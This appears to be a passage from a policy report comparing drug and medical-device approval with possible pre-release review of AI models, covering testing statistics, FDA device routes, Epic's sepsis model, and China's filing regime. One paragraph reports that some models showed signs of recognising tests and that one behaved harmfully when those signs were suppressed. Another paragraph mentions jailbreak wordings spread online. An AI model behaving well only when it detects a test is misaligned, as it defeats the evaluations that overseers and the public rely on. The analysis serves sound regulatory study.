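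A trial can show that a drug works without explaining how, because it has a comparison group. Suppose researchers randomly give a drug to 1,000 patients and a dummy pill to another 1,000, and 300 recover in the first group but only 200 in the second. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, diet, genes and anything else that affects recovery, including factors nobody has thought of, so either the drug or chance accounts for the difference. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drug's effect runs from about 6 to 14 percentage points, so the researchers can conclude that the drug helps.

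### Medicines that nobody could explain

According to FDA's *Step 4*, a drug application has to show that the drug is "safe and effective for its intended use in the population studied". That standard doesn't require an explanation of how the drug works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though why it works is still uncertain.

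The philosopher Alex London cited both drugs in 2019 to argue that tested reliability can matter more than explanation. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors often have better evidence that a treatment works than about why it works. London adds that attractive theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that this was false. Researchers also hoped that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped their trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

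London argues that if an opaque AI system detects a disease more accurately than a readable one, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss cases and needs some other benefit to justify that. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He makes this argument on the condition that hospitals use a system only for the particular tasks on which someone has tested it, and compare it with existing care in trials that measure what happens to patients.

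One of his examples shows why the condition matters. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. They had died less often in its records because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. London replies that the model accurately predicted who dies under usual care, and that nobody had tested whether it could predict who can do without that care. This is correct, but a trial of the second use might have exposed the fault only after some asthma patients had gone without intensive care. A doctor reading a simple model could have noticed the fault before the trial.

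*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) is probably the strongest reply to London. An accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well, and they tend to reject advice from a system that seems opaque, even when it has a good record. Suppose doctors alone are right 80 percent of the time, an opaque system 95 percent, and a readable system 90 percent. Suppose also that doctors follow the opaque system in only half of cases and the readable one in nine out of ten.

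| | Opaque system | Readable system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | 95% | 90% |
| Share of cases in which doctors follow it | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 87.5% | 89% |

In this invented case, the less accurate system produces better decisions. A hospital could find out whether real doctors behave this way by randomly assigning them to one system or the other and following their patients, which is close to what London recommends. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for changing what trials measure than for the claim that trials can't replace explanations. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits. A 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against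 all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

The choice may also require less sacrifice than London supposes. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models often perform as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful categories, such as a patient's age and test results. Her argument could well apply to the bank's lending model. It is of little help with chatbots, because nobody has built a readable model that can do what the leading language models do.

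### What a clean trial leaves possible

A trial in which nothing goes wrong does not show that nothing can. If a drug causes a serious reaction in a proportion *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no reactions among *n* patients is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before the chance of a clean result fell below 5 percent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3 ÷ *n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 patients without a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. If ten million people then take the drug, 10,000 of them could have the reaction.

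According to the FDA's guide, even the largest trials before approval have about 3,000 participants. If half of them take a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug. If none of those 1,500 has a particular reaction, we can be 95% confident only that the drug causes it in fewer than about 1 in 500 patients, rather than the 1 in 1,000 if all 3,000 had taken it. This calculation works only for reactions that almost never occur without the drug. A few extra heart attacks are much harder to detect, because some patients in both groups would have had one anyway.

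Monitoring after release can detect risks far too rare for a trial to find. About 22,000 people received Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine in its main trial, enough to measure a risk of one in several thousand. In April 2021, US authorities paused the vaccine after six cases of a rare kind of blood clot among almost seven million doses.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model, with requests in place of patients. A model that answers 100 million requests a day and gives a seriously harmful answer to one in a million would give 100 such answers a day. The table shows what an examiner could conclude if tests drawn at random from ordinary requests produced no harmful answers.

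| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Harmful answers a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Showing that the model fails no more than once in a million requests therefore takes at least three million tests without a failure. Requiring this would also reject many models that meet the standard. A model that fails once in two million requests would pass just 22 percent of the time. A test of 10.5 million requests that allowed up to five failures would protect equally well against a bad model, and would pass the better one 57 percent of the time.

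A developer can run millions of requests quickly, but somebody has to judge the answers. At a minute each, three million answers would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. Another model could do most of the judging, but it would introduce new errors. If it missed half of the harmful answers, the examiner would need twice as many tests. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, people would have about 3,000 false alarms to check, which is manageable. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand evidence on this scale for ordinary use.

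An estimate of how often a model will fail in ordinary use doesn't hold when users try to make it fail. Suppose a certain kind of failure occurs in one ordinary request in ten million, which is ten times a day if the model gets 100 million requests a day. If someone finds a wording that reliably triggers the failure and posts it online, and 50,000 people try it the next day, there will be about 50,000 failures that day, even though the model hasn't changed. Patients have no comparable way to seek out a drug's rare reactions and pass them on to others.

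More random tests do not solve this, because the failure rate now depends on how hard people search and how widely they share what they find. An examiner can instead hire skilled attackers and record how long they take to succeed. If 20 of them fail after 50 hours each, she learns something about how much effort an attack takes. She still can't convert that into a number of harmful answers a day, and someone cleverer may succeed in an hour. An average failure rate can also mislead, because one answer that helps a person make a weapon could do more harm than thousands of others combined.

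### Five conditions for a useful trial

The rule of three works for medicines because drug trials usually have the things it requires, which are a fixed product, a stated use, a representative sample, a measurable outcome, and subjects who do not choose their responses in order to pass. A frontier model meets some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | A medicine | A frontier model |
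|---|---|---|
| Fixed product | Every pill follows the same recipe | Yes, if the developer freezes the whole system |
| Stated use | A named illness | No, though a product built on the model may have one |
| Representative sample | Patients similar to those who will take it | Partly, for ordinary requests |
| Measurable outcome | Survival, for example, or blood pressure | For some tasks |
| Response that is not a strategy to pass | A tumour cannot recognise a trial | Not reliably |

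A developer could largely meet the first condition by keeping the parameters, tools and instructions unchanged after a test. A regulator could confirm that two copies of the parameters are identical, which no one can do for two batches of pills. But developers change their systems often, and a strict rule would require them to repeat at least some tests after each change, including urgent repairs to safeguards.

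Approval for a stated use is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the model has many uses and a trial of one provides little evidence about the others. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's approach fits specific applications best, since an examiner can check whether a product is safe and effective for its purpose. The underlying model's possible harms may be impossible to list in advance. The FDA already reviews medical devices that are learned systems with a narrow purpose. Even for medicines, trials don't cover every use, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an illness nobody has tested it on.

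Samples are imperfect in medicine as well. London notes that the patients doctors see often differ from those in trials, for instance by having several illnesses at once. An AI developer may be able to get a more representative sample, since it can draw tests from millions of real requests to its previous model if it protects users' privacy. But people will ask a more capable model for new things that the old requests don't include.

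How easily an outcome can be measured depends on the task. An examiner can quickly check a sum or run a piece of code. Learning whether months of conversation with a chatbot make people lonelier or change their politics takes longer, but it can be done. The experiment on X's feed measured a shift in opinion by assigning people to feeds at random, as a drug trial would.

The last condition is the most worrying. Patients know they are in a trial, and their hopes can affect how they feel, so researchers use dummy pills and try to keep patients from knowing who has the real one. Nobody has an equally dependable way to keep a model from recognising a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra both showed signs of suspecting a test, and when researchers suppressed those signs in Claude, it sometimes behaved harmfully.

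If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, running three million tests instead of 3,000 doesn't help. The rule of three would give the examiner a precise upper limit on how often the model fails in tests, but not on how often it fails in real use. She could make the tests more realistic, for example by replaying real requests, but a model that acts on a user's behalf might still detect that its bank account or email server was simulated. The possibility that a model behaves differently when tested is the strongest reason to combine trials with the imperfect methods of looking inside it, even for someone who accepts London's argument about medicine.

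### Approving what harms and delaying what helps

A regulator can make the mistake of approving a product that does harm or holding back one that would have helped. In medicine, many patients have died from each kind of mistake.

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart disease is common, so individual cases caused by the drug were hard to recognise. A drug that has passed its trials can still do great damage in this way.

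A 1992 law allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and use the money to review applications faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under this law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. On these figures, faster review saved more years of life than it lost. But the calculation leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, and it depends on estimates of how much each new drug helped. One drawback of the fees, which the AI Now Institute emphasises, is that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies whose products it reviews.

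Drug regulators have reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. The victims of a bad drug can testify before Congress, while people who die because a drug is still under review usually never learn that it would have saved them. An AI regulator would probably feel the same pressure. If it approved a model that then helped someone attack a hospital, people would blame the regulator, but few would notice if a delayed approval set back a medical discovery by six months.

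Very roughly, a review is worth the delay if

chance of a serious fault × chance that the review catches it × harm prevented > benefit lost through delay

Suppose one model in 20 has a serious fault, the review catches half of such faults, and the review takes two months. The harm prevented by catching one fault would have to exceed the value of about 80 months of a model's use. A tendency to make mistakes in recipes would do far less harm than that, but a serious contribution to a biological attack might do many times more. The case for approval is therefore strongest for severe harms, and the review has to be good enough to find them. To apply the formula, a regulator also needs evidence of a model's benefits. AI Now Institute points out that AI policy has concentrated on harms and has rarely made developers prove their claims of benefit, whereas the FDA evaluates both together.

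A review of an AI model need not take 10.5 years. Much of the time in a drug trial is waiting for patients to recover or fall ill, whereas an AI model can answer millions of test requests in days. Tests of slow effects on users would still take months, and the developer might have a newer model ready by then, so a regulator may have to rely on monitoring after release to detect those effects.

A regulator can rely more on monitoring if it can undo a mistake. Fewer than six gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide escaped the recall, and they killed more than 100 people. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within minutes, faster than anyone can recall a drug. But if the developer has published the model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. The same doubtful test result could therefore justify a closely monitored release if the developer keeps the parameters, and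 a refusal if it plans to publish them.

### Knowledge that approval creates

Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out, AI Now Institute reports. Companies could once sell a drug without knowing whether it helped anyone, and a careful study could only put their sales at risk. After 1962, they could not sell a new drug without such studies. The number of clinical trials then rose sharply, according to Global Health NOW.

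The 1962 amendments required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone were also effective. By 1984 the agency had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Requiring companies to disclose their research could not have revealed this, because in many cases nobody had done the research.

Kapczynski's claim is more convincing about whether drugs work than about how they work. A company must show that a drug works to get it approved, but it can win approval for a drug like lithium without explaining how it works. Advances in biology and public research funding surely also contributed to knowledge of mechanisms. Still, a company that must get its drugs through expensive trials has a reason to learn why its candidates fail, and it has to keep records that others can learn from.

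Most AI developers are closer to drug companies before 1962, and few of those in the transparency index published the results of risk tests at launch. Under a disclosure law, a company can often comply by reporting that it did not run a test. If it needed approval, it could not sell its model without the test, so paying for the research would become part of the cost of selling.

This could matter most for questions that companies now have little reason to answer. Nobody has measured how often internal scans miss faults that weren't planted, or how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. If a regulator refused to accept safety claims without such figures, developers would have a commercial reason to produce them, though they might still fail. Drug companies have spent decades and a great deal of money on treatments to slow Alzheimer's disease, with little success.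 If nobody finds a way to measure a hidden aim, the regulator will have to decide whether to refuse every model or approve some without knowing whether they have one.

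## Medical software that learns, under the US device regulator

The FDA already decides whether some AI systems may go on sale, because it regulates software for diagnosing and treating disease as a medical device. Most of this software has a single stated use, such as finding a possible bleed on a brain scan, so it is easier to test than a chatbot. But the FDA asks for much less evidence for most AI devices than for a drug.

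### Three routes to market

The FDA places devices in three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes how a device's class affects its route to market. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted how many of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 had taken each route.

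| Route | Devices it is for | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, and similar to a device already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device in purpose, technology and performance | 877 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on the market | That the device is safe and effective in its own right | 22 |
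| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective | 2 |

The other two devices were exempt from 510(k) review.

Suppose a company has a new program that flags possible bleeds on brain scans. The company picks an earlier program with the same purpose and runs the new one on several hundred stored scans for which doctors have already established the diagnosis. If the new program does about as well as the earlier one, the FDA can clear it without a study in which doctors use it on patients.

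Comparing a new device with an earlier one saves companies from repeating work, but small losses can add up. If the FDA accepted five programs in a row that each found one percentage point fewer of the bleeds than the last, the share found could fall from 95 to 90 percent. The earlier device may also have had little evidence behind it. Windecker and colleagues note that the rules even allow comparison with a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

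According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995 and had authorised about 1,450 by June 2026. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives a newer but unofficial figure of more than 1,600 in September. About three-quarters of the devices help to read scans and other medical images.

### The evidence behind authorised devices

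Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public documents on all 903 devices. Companies had reported a clinical study for 505 of them and no study for 218. For the remaining 180, it was unclear from the documents whether there had been a study. The study design was missing in 259 of the 505 cases, and only 12 of the studies were randomised. Fewer than a third gave results for men and women separately, and fewer than a quarter gave them by age. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would often have been unable to tell whether anyone had tested a device on people like them.

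In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials the main measure was accuracy or another substitute for benefit to patients, and in three it was a measure such as speed of work. The other three mainly measured what happened to patients, such as whether they died or became seriously ill.

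The true number is probably higher than three. The researchers searched for publications by device name and followed links to trials from the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance. They acknowledge that they may have undercounted. They also did not compare AI devices with other devices.

Some devices don't need a trial of this kind. If a program measures the volume of a heart chamber, comparing its measurements with those of specialists may be enough. But a program that warns of an emergency helps only if staff act on the warning in time, and stored records can't show whether they will.

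Recalls provide some evidence about whether weak testing leads to problems later. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

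*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied.

| Clinical study before authorisation | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

A clinical study might prevent recalls by exposing faults early, but the devices also differed in other ways. Makers recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1 percent of those that were software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and other characteristics, and estimated that a typical device had a 4.9 percent chance of being recalled within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance with one. Both estimates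 are so uncertain that there may be no difference. Recalls also miss some faults, since a company may fix software with an update it never labels a recall.

### The Epic sepsis model

Some medical software goes through none of these routes. Under a 2016 law, software that advises a health professional is not a device if it meets certain conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Opacity is therefore a reason for review under the law. MedCity News (2026) reports that, in practice, many AI tools for detecting sepsis reached hospitals as decision support without FDA review.

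Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and it kills many hospital patients whom earlier treatment might have saved. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The table is calculated from the counts in their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, at their alert threshold of 6.

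| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Of its 6,971 alerts, 6,128 (88 percent) were false. An alarm that went off at random equally often would have caught 18 percent of the cases. Doctors had recognised many of the cases themselves, and only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have dealt with about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have hastened.

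Epic replied that hospitals could reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's own, more favourable analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition of sepsis taken from billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

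This model was opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. It was a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a fixed number and adds up the results, much as the model of cars' fuel use does. One of the facts was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that using this fact contributed to the model's poor performance. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a warning that depends on the prescription may come too late to help. An outside doctor who saw the list of inputs could have raised this problem before hospitals relied on the score.

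Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients in four health systems, covering 227,091 visits. One standard measure is the probability that a patient who has sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, where 50 percent is no better than chance. The old version achieved between 65 and 84 percent on this measure, and the new one between 82 and 92 percent. With each version set to catch 60 percent of cases, 7 to 14 percent of the old version's alerts were correct, compared with 13 to 26 percent of the new one's.

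The new version is clearly better, though most of its alerts are still false. The study may somewhat overstate its performance, because it used orders for blood cultures and antibiotics to decide who had sepsis, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. The study found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched, which makes a large distortion less likely. As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

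In May 2026 Bayesian Health became the first company to obtain FDA clearance for an AI system that monitors patients continuously for sepsis. Its chief executive, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News that the company had spent years working with the agency on a reliable definition of sepsis, on tests in different hospitals and on the risks of missed cases and too many alerts. Epic and the Michigan researchers had disagreed about how to define sepsis.

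Most of the cleared device's warnings were still false alarms. Only 11.7 percent were right, according to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, close to the 12 percent for Epic's original model. But only about 3 percent of the patients in that test had sepsis, against almost 7 percent in Michigan. Sepsis was therefore about four times as likely after a warning from Bayesian's device as before it, but less than twice as likely after an alert from Epic's original model. This comparison is rough, because one figure counts individual warnings and the other counts hospital stays.

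It is unclear how many future tools will need clearance. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and removed most of the wording that automatically classed software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device, according to National Law Review. Lawyers read the revision differently. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, criticise the agency for making more than minor changes without asking for public comment.

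### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's device review is designed for products that stay largely the same after they go on sale. A company that changes a device generally has to make a new submission, which is a heavy burden if it wants to retrain a model every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed companies to include a "predetermined change control plan" in their original submission, describing the changes they intend to make and how they will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

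The maker of the brain-scan program might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release a new version only if it finds at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The maker could then update the program every quarter. Using the program on children, or to look for tumours, would be outside the plan and would need a new submission.

Such a plan needs careful testing rules. Suppose a version that is too weak has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent. The FDA could guard against this by requiring fresh test scans or limiting the number of attempts. A fixed minimum also prevents the gradual decline that can occur when a company compares each version only with the last.

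A plan covers changes that the company makes, but a device can get worse even if the company changes nothing. Windecker and colleagues note that a hospital's patients may change over time, or the hospital may replace its scanners, so that the images no longer resemble the training data. Hospitals can also differ widely from one another. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the second version of Epic's model needed an alert threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. Somebody therefore has to keep checking performance in each hospital. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure that performance, and Congress has since required the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices in use.

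### Examining generative AI somewhat like a doctor

Change plans suit companies that control their own models and can predict how they will change them. But many devices based on generative AI, which produces text or images, will depend on another company's model and accept almost any question. The Congressional Research Service found no such device that the FDA had authorised by June 2026, although in March the agency gave a patient-facing RecovryAI application a status meant to speed up development and review.

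On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review generative AI devices. It would usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs, but the range of possible inputs to these devices may be too large for that. The agency is considering an approach inspired by "how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It would test the finished product as patients or doctors would use it, rather than the foundation model alone.

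Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-part evaluation. In benchmarking, the device would answer test questions on medical knowledge, safety and communication, and carry out tasks with several steps if it is built to do so. In clinical confirmation, the company would check the device under more realistic conditions, perhaps using past patients' records or a "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases but staff don't act on its answers. For some devices, the FDA might want a full study with patients.

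The FDA would require more evidence for devices that act more independently or could do more harm with a wrong answer. A program that gives a doctor a risk score would need less evidence than one that tells a patient whether to go to an emergency department. This standard is hard to apply to a long conversation, because a chatbot may start with general information and gradually begin telling the patient what to do.

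Examination results are weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a doctor's. A medical graduate who answers hard questions about heart disease can almost certainly also read a dose correctly and notice that two records belong to different people. A model may answer the same questions but fail at those simpler tasks. It may also have seen the test questions in training. Shadow deployment would help with both problems, because live cases are new and include the untidy details that examinations leave out. It would also make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested. But shadow deployment couldn't show how patients would respond to the device's advice, so a patient-facing device would probably still need a study in which people use it.

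Dependence on outside suppliers is harder to solve. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for patients recovering from surgery, built on a model it rents from an AI developer. The developer updates the model to refuse more questions about opioids. The next day, a patient who asks whether she has taken a dangerous dose gets a refusal instead of instructions to call for help. The chatbot's maker has changed nothing and may not know about the update.

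The FDA asks how a device maker should detect such changes and which of them should need its permission. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a supplier's model can control when a device refuses to answer and which version it runs, while the device maker sees little of how the model works. One possibility is a voluntary file in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information to use when reviewing devices built on the model. Submitting the file would not amount to approval of the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

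A file would let the FDA see information that a supplier won't share with its customers, but it would go out of date at the next update. A better safeguard would be a contract requiring the supplier to keep the tested version available and give notice before any change. This resembles the stable access that Charnock and colleagues want for evaluators. A large hospital company might obtain such a contract, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's usual terms. The FDA's most direct power is to refuse the device maker permission to sell.

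The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This seems reasonable for a tool that drafts notes for a doctor to check, but much less so for one that tells patients whether they need an ambulance, because monitoring would detect some errors only after patients had been harmed. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it changes no policy and does not settle whether the agency would need new powers. The comment period closed on 19 October.

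### Too weak, or too slow

Abulibdeh and colleagues want much stricter review. They would require tests on varied past data before clearance, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards that measures patient outcomes. The strongest evidence for their position is that the present system requires little even of risky products. All six implanted AI devices that Windecker and colleagues found had gone through the 510(k) route, and makers later recalled two of them, though six is too few to estimate a recall rate.

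The trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose might still be too small. In the four health systems that used Epic's second version, about 10 percent of patients with sepsis died in hospital. If a better alarm reduced this to 9 percent, a trial would need roughly 27,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The four systems recorded only 7,401 cases during the study. A trial with 2,000 sepsis patients would have the same chance only if deaths fell to about 6.5 percent. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that software may be obsolete by the time a trial ends.

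Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which clearance would expire unless the company produced confirming evidence. Patients could use the device in the meantime, and the company would have a strong reason to finish the study.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that review keeps useful tools from patients. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the January guidance was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and the agency has considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review. Supporters of lighter rules can point out that about 94 percent of the devices Lee and colleagues studied had never been recalled. A strict trial requirement would have delayed many of these devices along with the faulty ones.

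When Epic's second version correctly predicted sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed they suspected it, depending on the health system. If Epic had needed clearance and obtained it only when Bayesian did, hospitals would have waited almost four years for those warnings. But the lack of review also let the weaker original version into hundreds of hospitals. Nobody can yet say how many deaths such a delay would have caused, because Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the new alerts reduced deaths.

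The evidence that review is too weak is better than the evidence that it is too slow, given that 97 percent of AI devices took a route that often requires no clinical study. The complaint about delay is stronger for generative AI, because patients can already ask a general chatbot about their symptoms. Delaying a medical version may leave them with a tool that nobody has tested for medical use.

Companies also argue that the cost of compliance favours large firms. A $5 million study is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but may be unaffordable for a new one. The figures on devices give this argument only limited support. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study, so private companies made nearly half. However, some of those private companies are large, and a list of authorised devices omits products from companies that gave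 up. The 510(k) route also helps later entrants, who can compare their product with one whose maker paid for the original evidence.

Epic, the large firm, benefited from not having its sepsis model reviewed. It could offer the model to hospitals that already used its records software without first showing the FDA that the model worked, while Bayesian, a startup, spent years obtaining clearance. Requiring both companies to pass the same test would have let hospitals compare their models more fairly.

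Generative AI could favour large firms more. A company that builds both the model and the medical product knows when the model will change and can test the new version beforehand, while a smaller competitor depends on what its supplier chooses to reveal. Companies could more easily share the cost of testing. The FDA has asked whether independent organisations could maintain test data and carry out parts of the assessment, which would spare each small company from assembling thousands of medical cases of its own.

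## China's filing requirement before public release

In China, chatbots for the public normally have to pass a government review before they launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, runs the review, and 988 generative AI services had completed it by June 2026. By the same date, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI. CAC officials can't interpret a model's parameters any better than anyone else can, so they judge models mainly by their answers.

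### A filing that works like a permission

The legal basis for the filing requirement is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other regulators issued in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company or university that develops a model, or uses one internally, without offering it to the public. Every covered service must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

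The measures don't explicitly require a provider to get permission before launching. They refer to a 2022 procedure for recommendation algorithms, under which a company filed within ten working days of starting its service. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through the process, and found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that officials treat generative AI very differently. The lawyers described an older filing that is largely a formality and a newer one, for generative models that the public can use, that involves repeated tests by the authorities. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, also describe a "dual filing" requirement.

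Specialists have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that lawyers had observed many companies only having to register their assessments with a local CAC office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote that officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for chatbots and image generators. Officials can test these before release and keep them offline, so the filing is a form of approval in practice.

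A Hangzhou company that has built a chatbot, for example, sends the provincial authority a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts that let officials question the model. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The provincial office passes the filing to the central CAC, which accepts it and then publishes the service's name on a list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about some of this, including whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward documents.

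A company whose app directly calls somebody else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office.

One employee's account shows how informal the main review can be. In a July 2024 Financial Times article, quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special CAC team came to the company's office and carried out the audit in its conference room. The company failed the first time without a clear reason, asked its peers what might be wrong, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

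### Filings, waiting times and refusals

The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest count of 1,245 services. The earlier figures in the table also come from the CAC, as reported in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (China Daily, 2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

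| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered locally |
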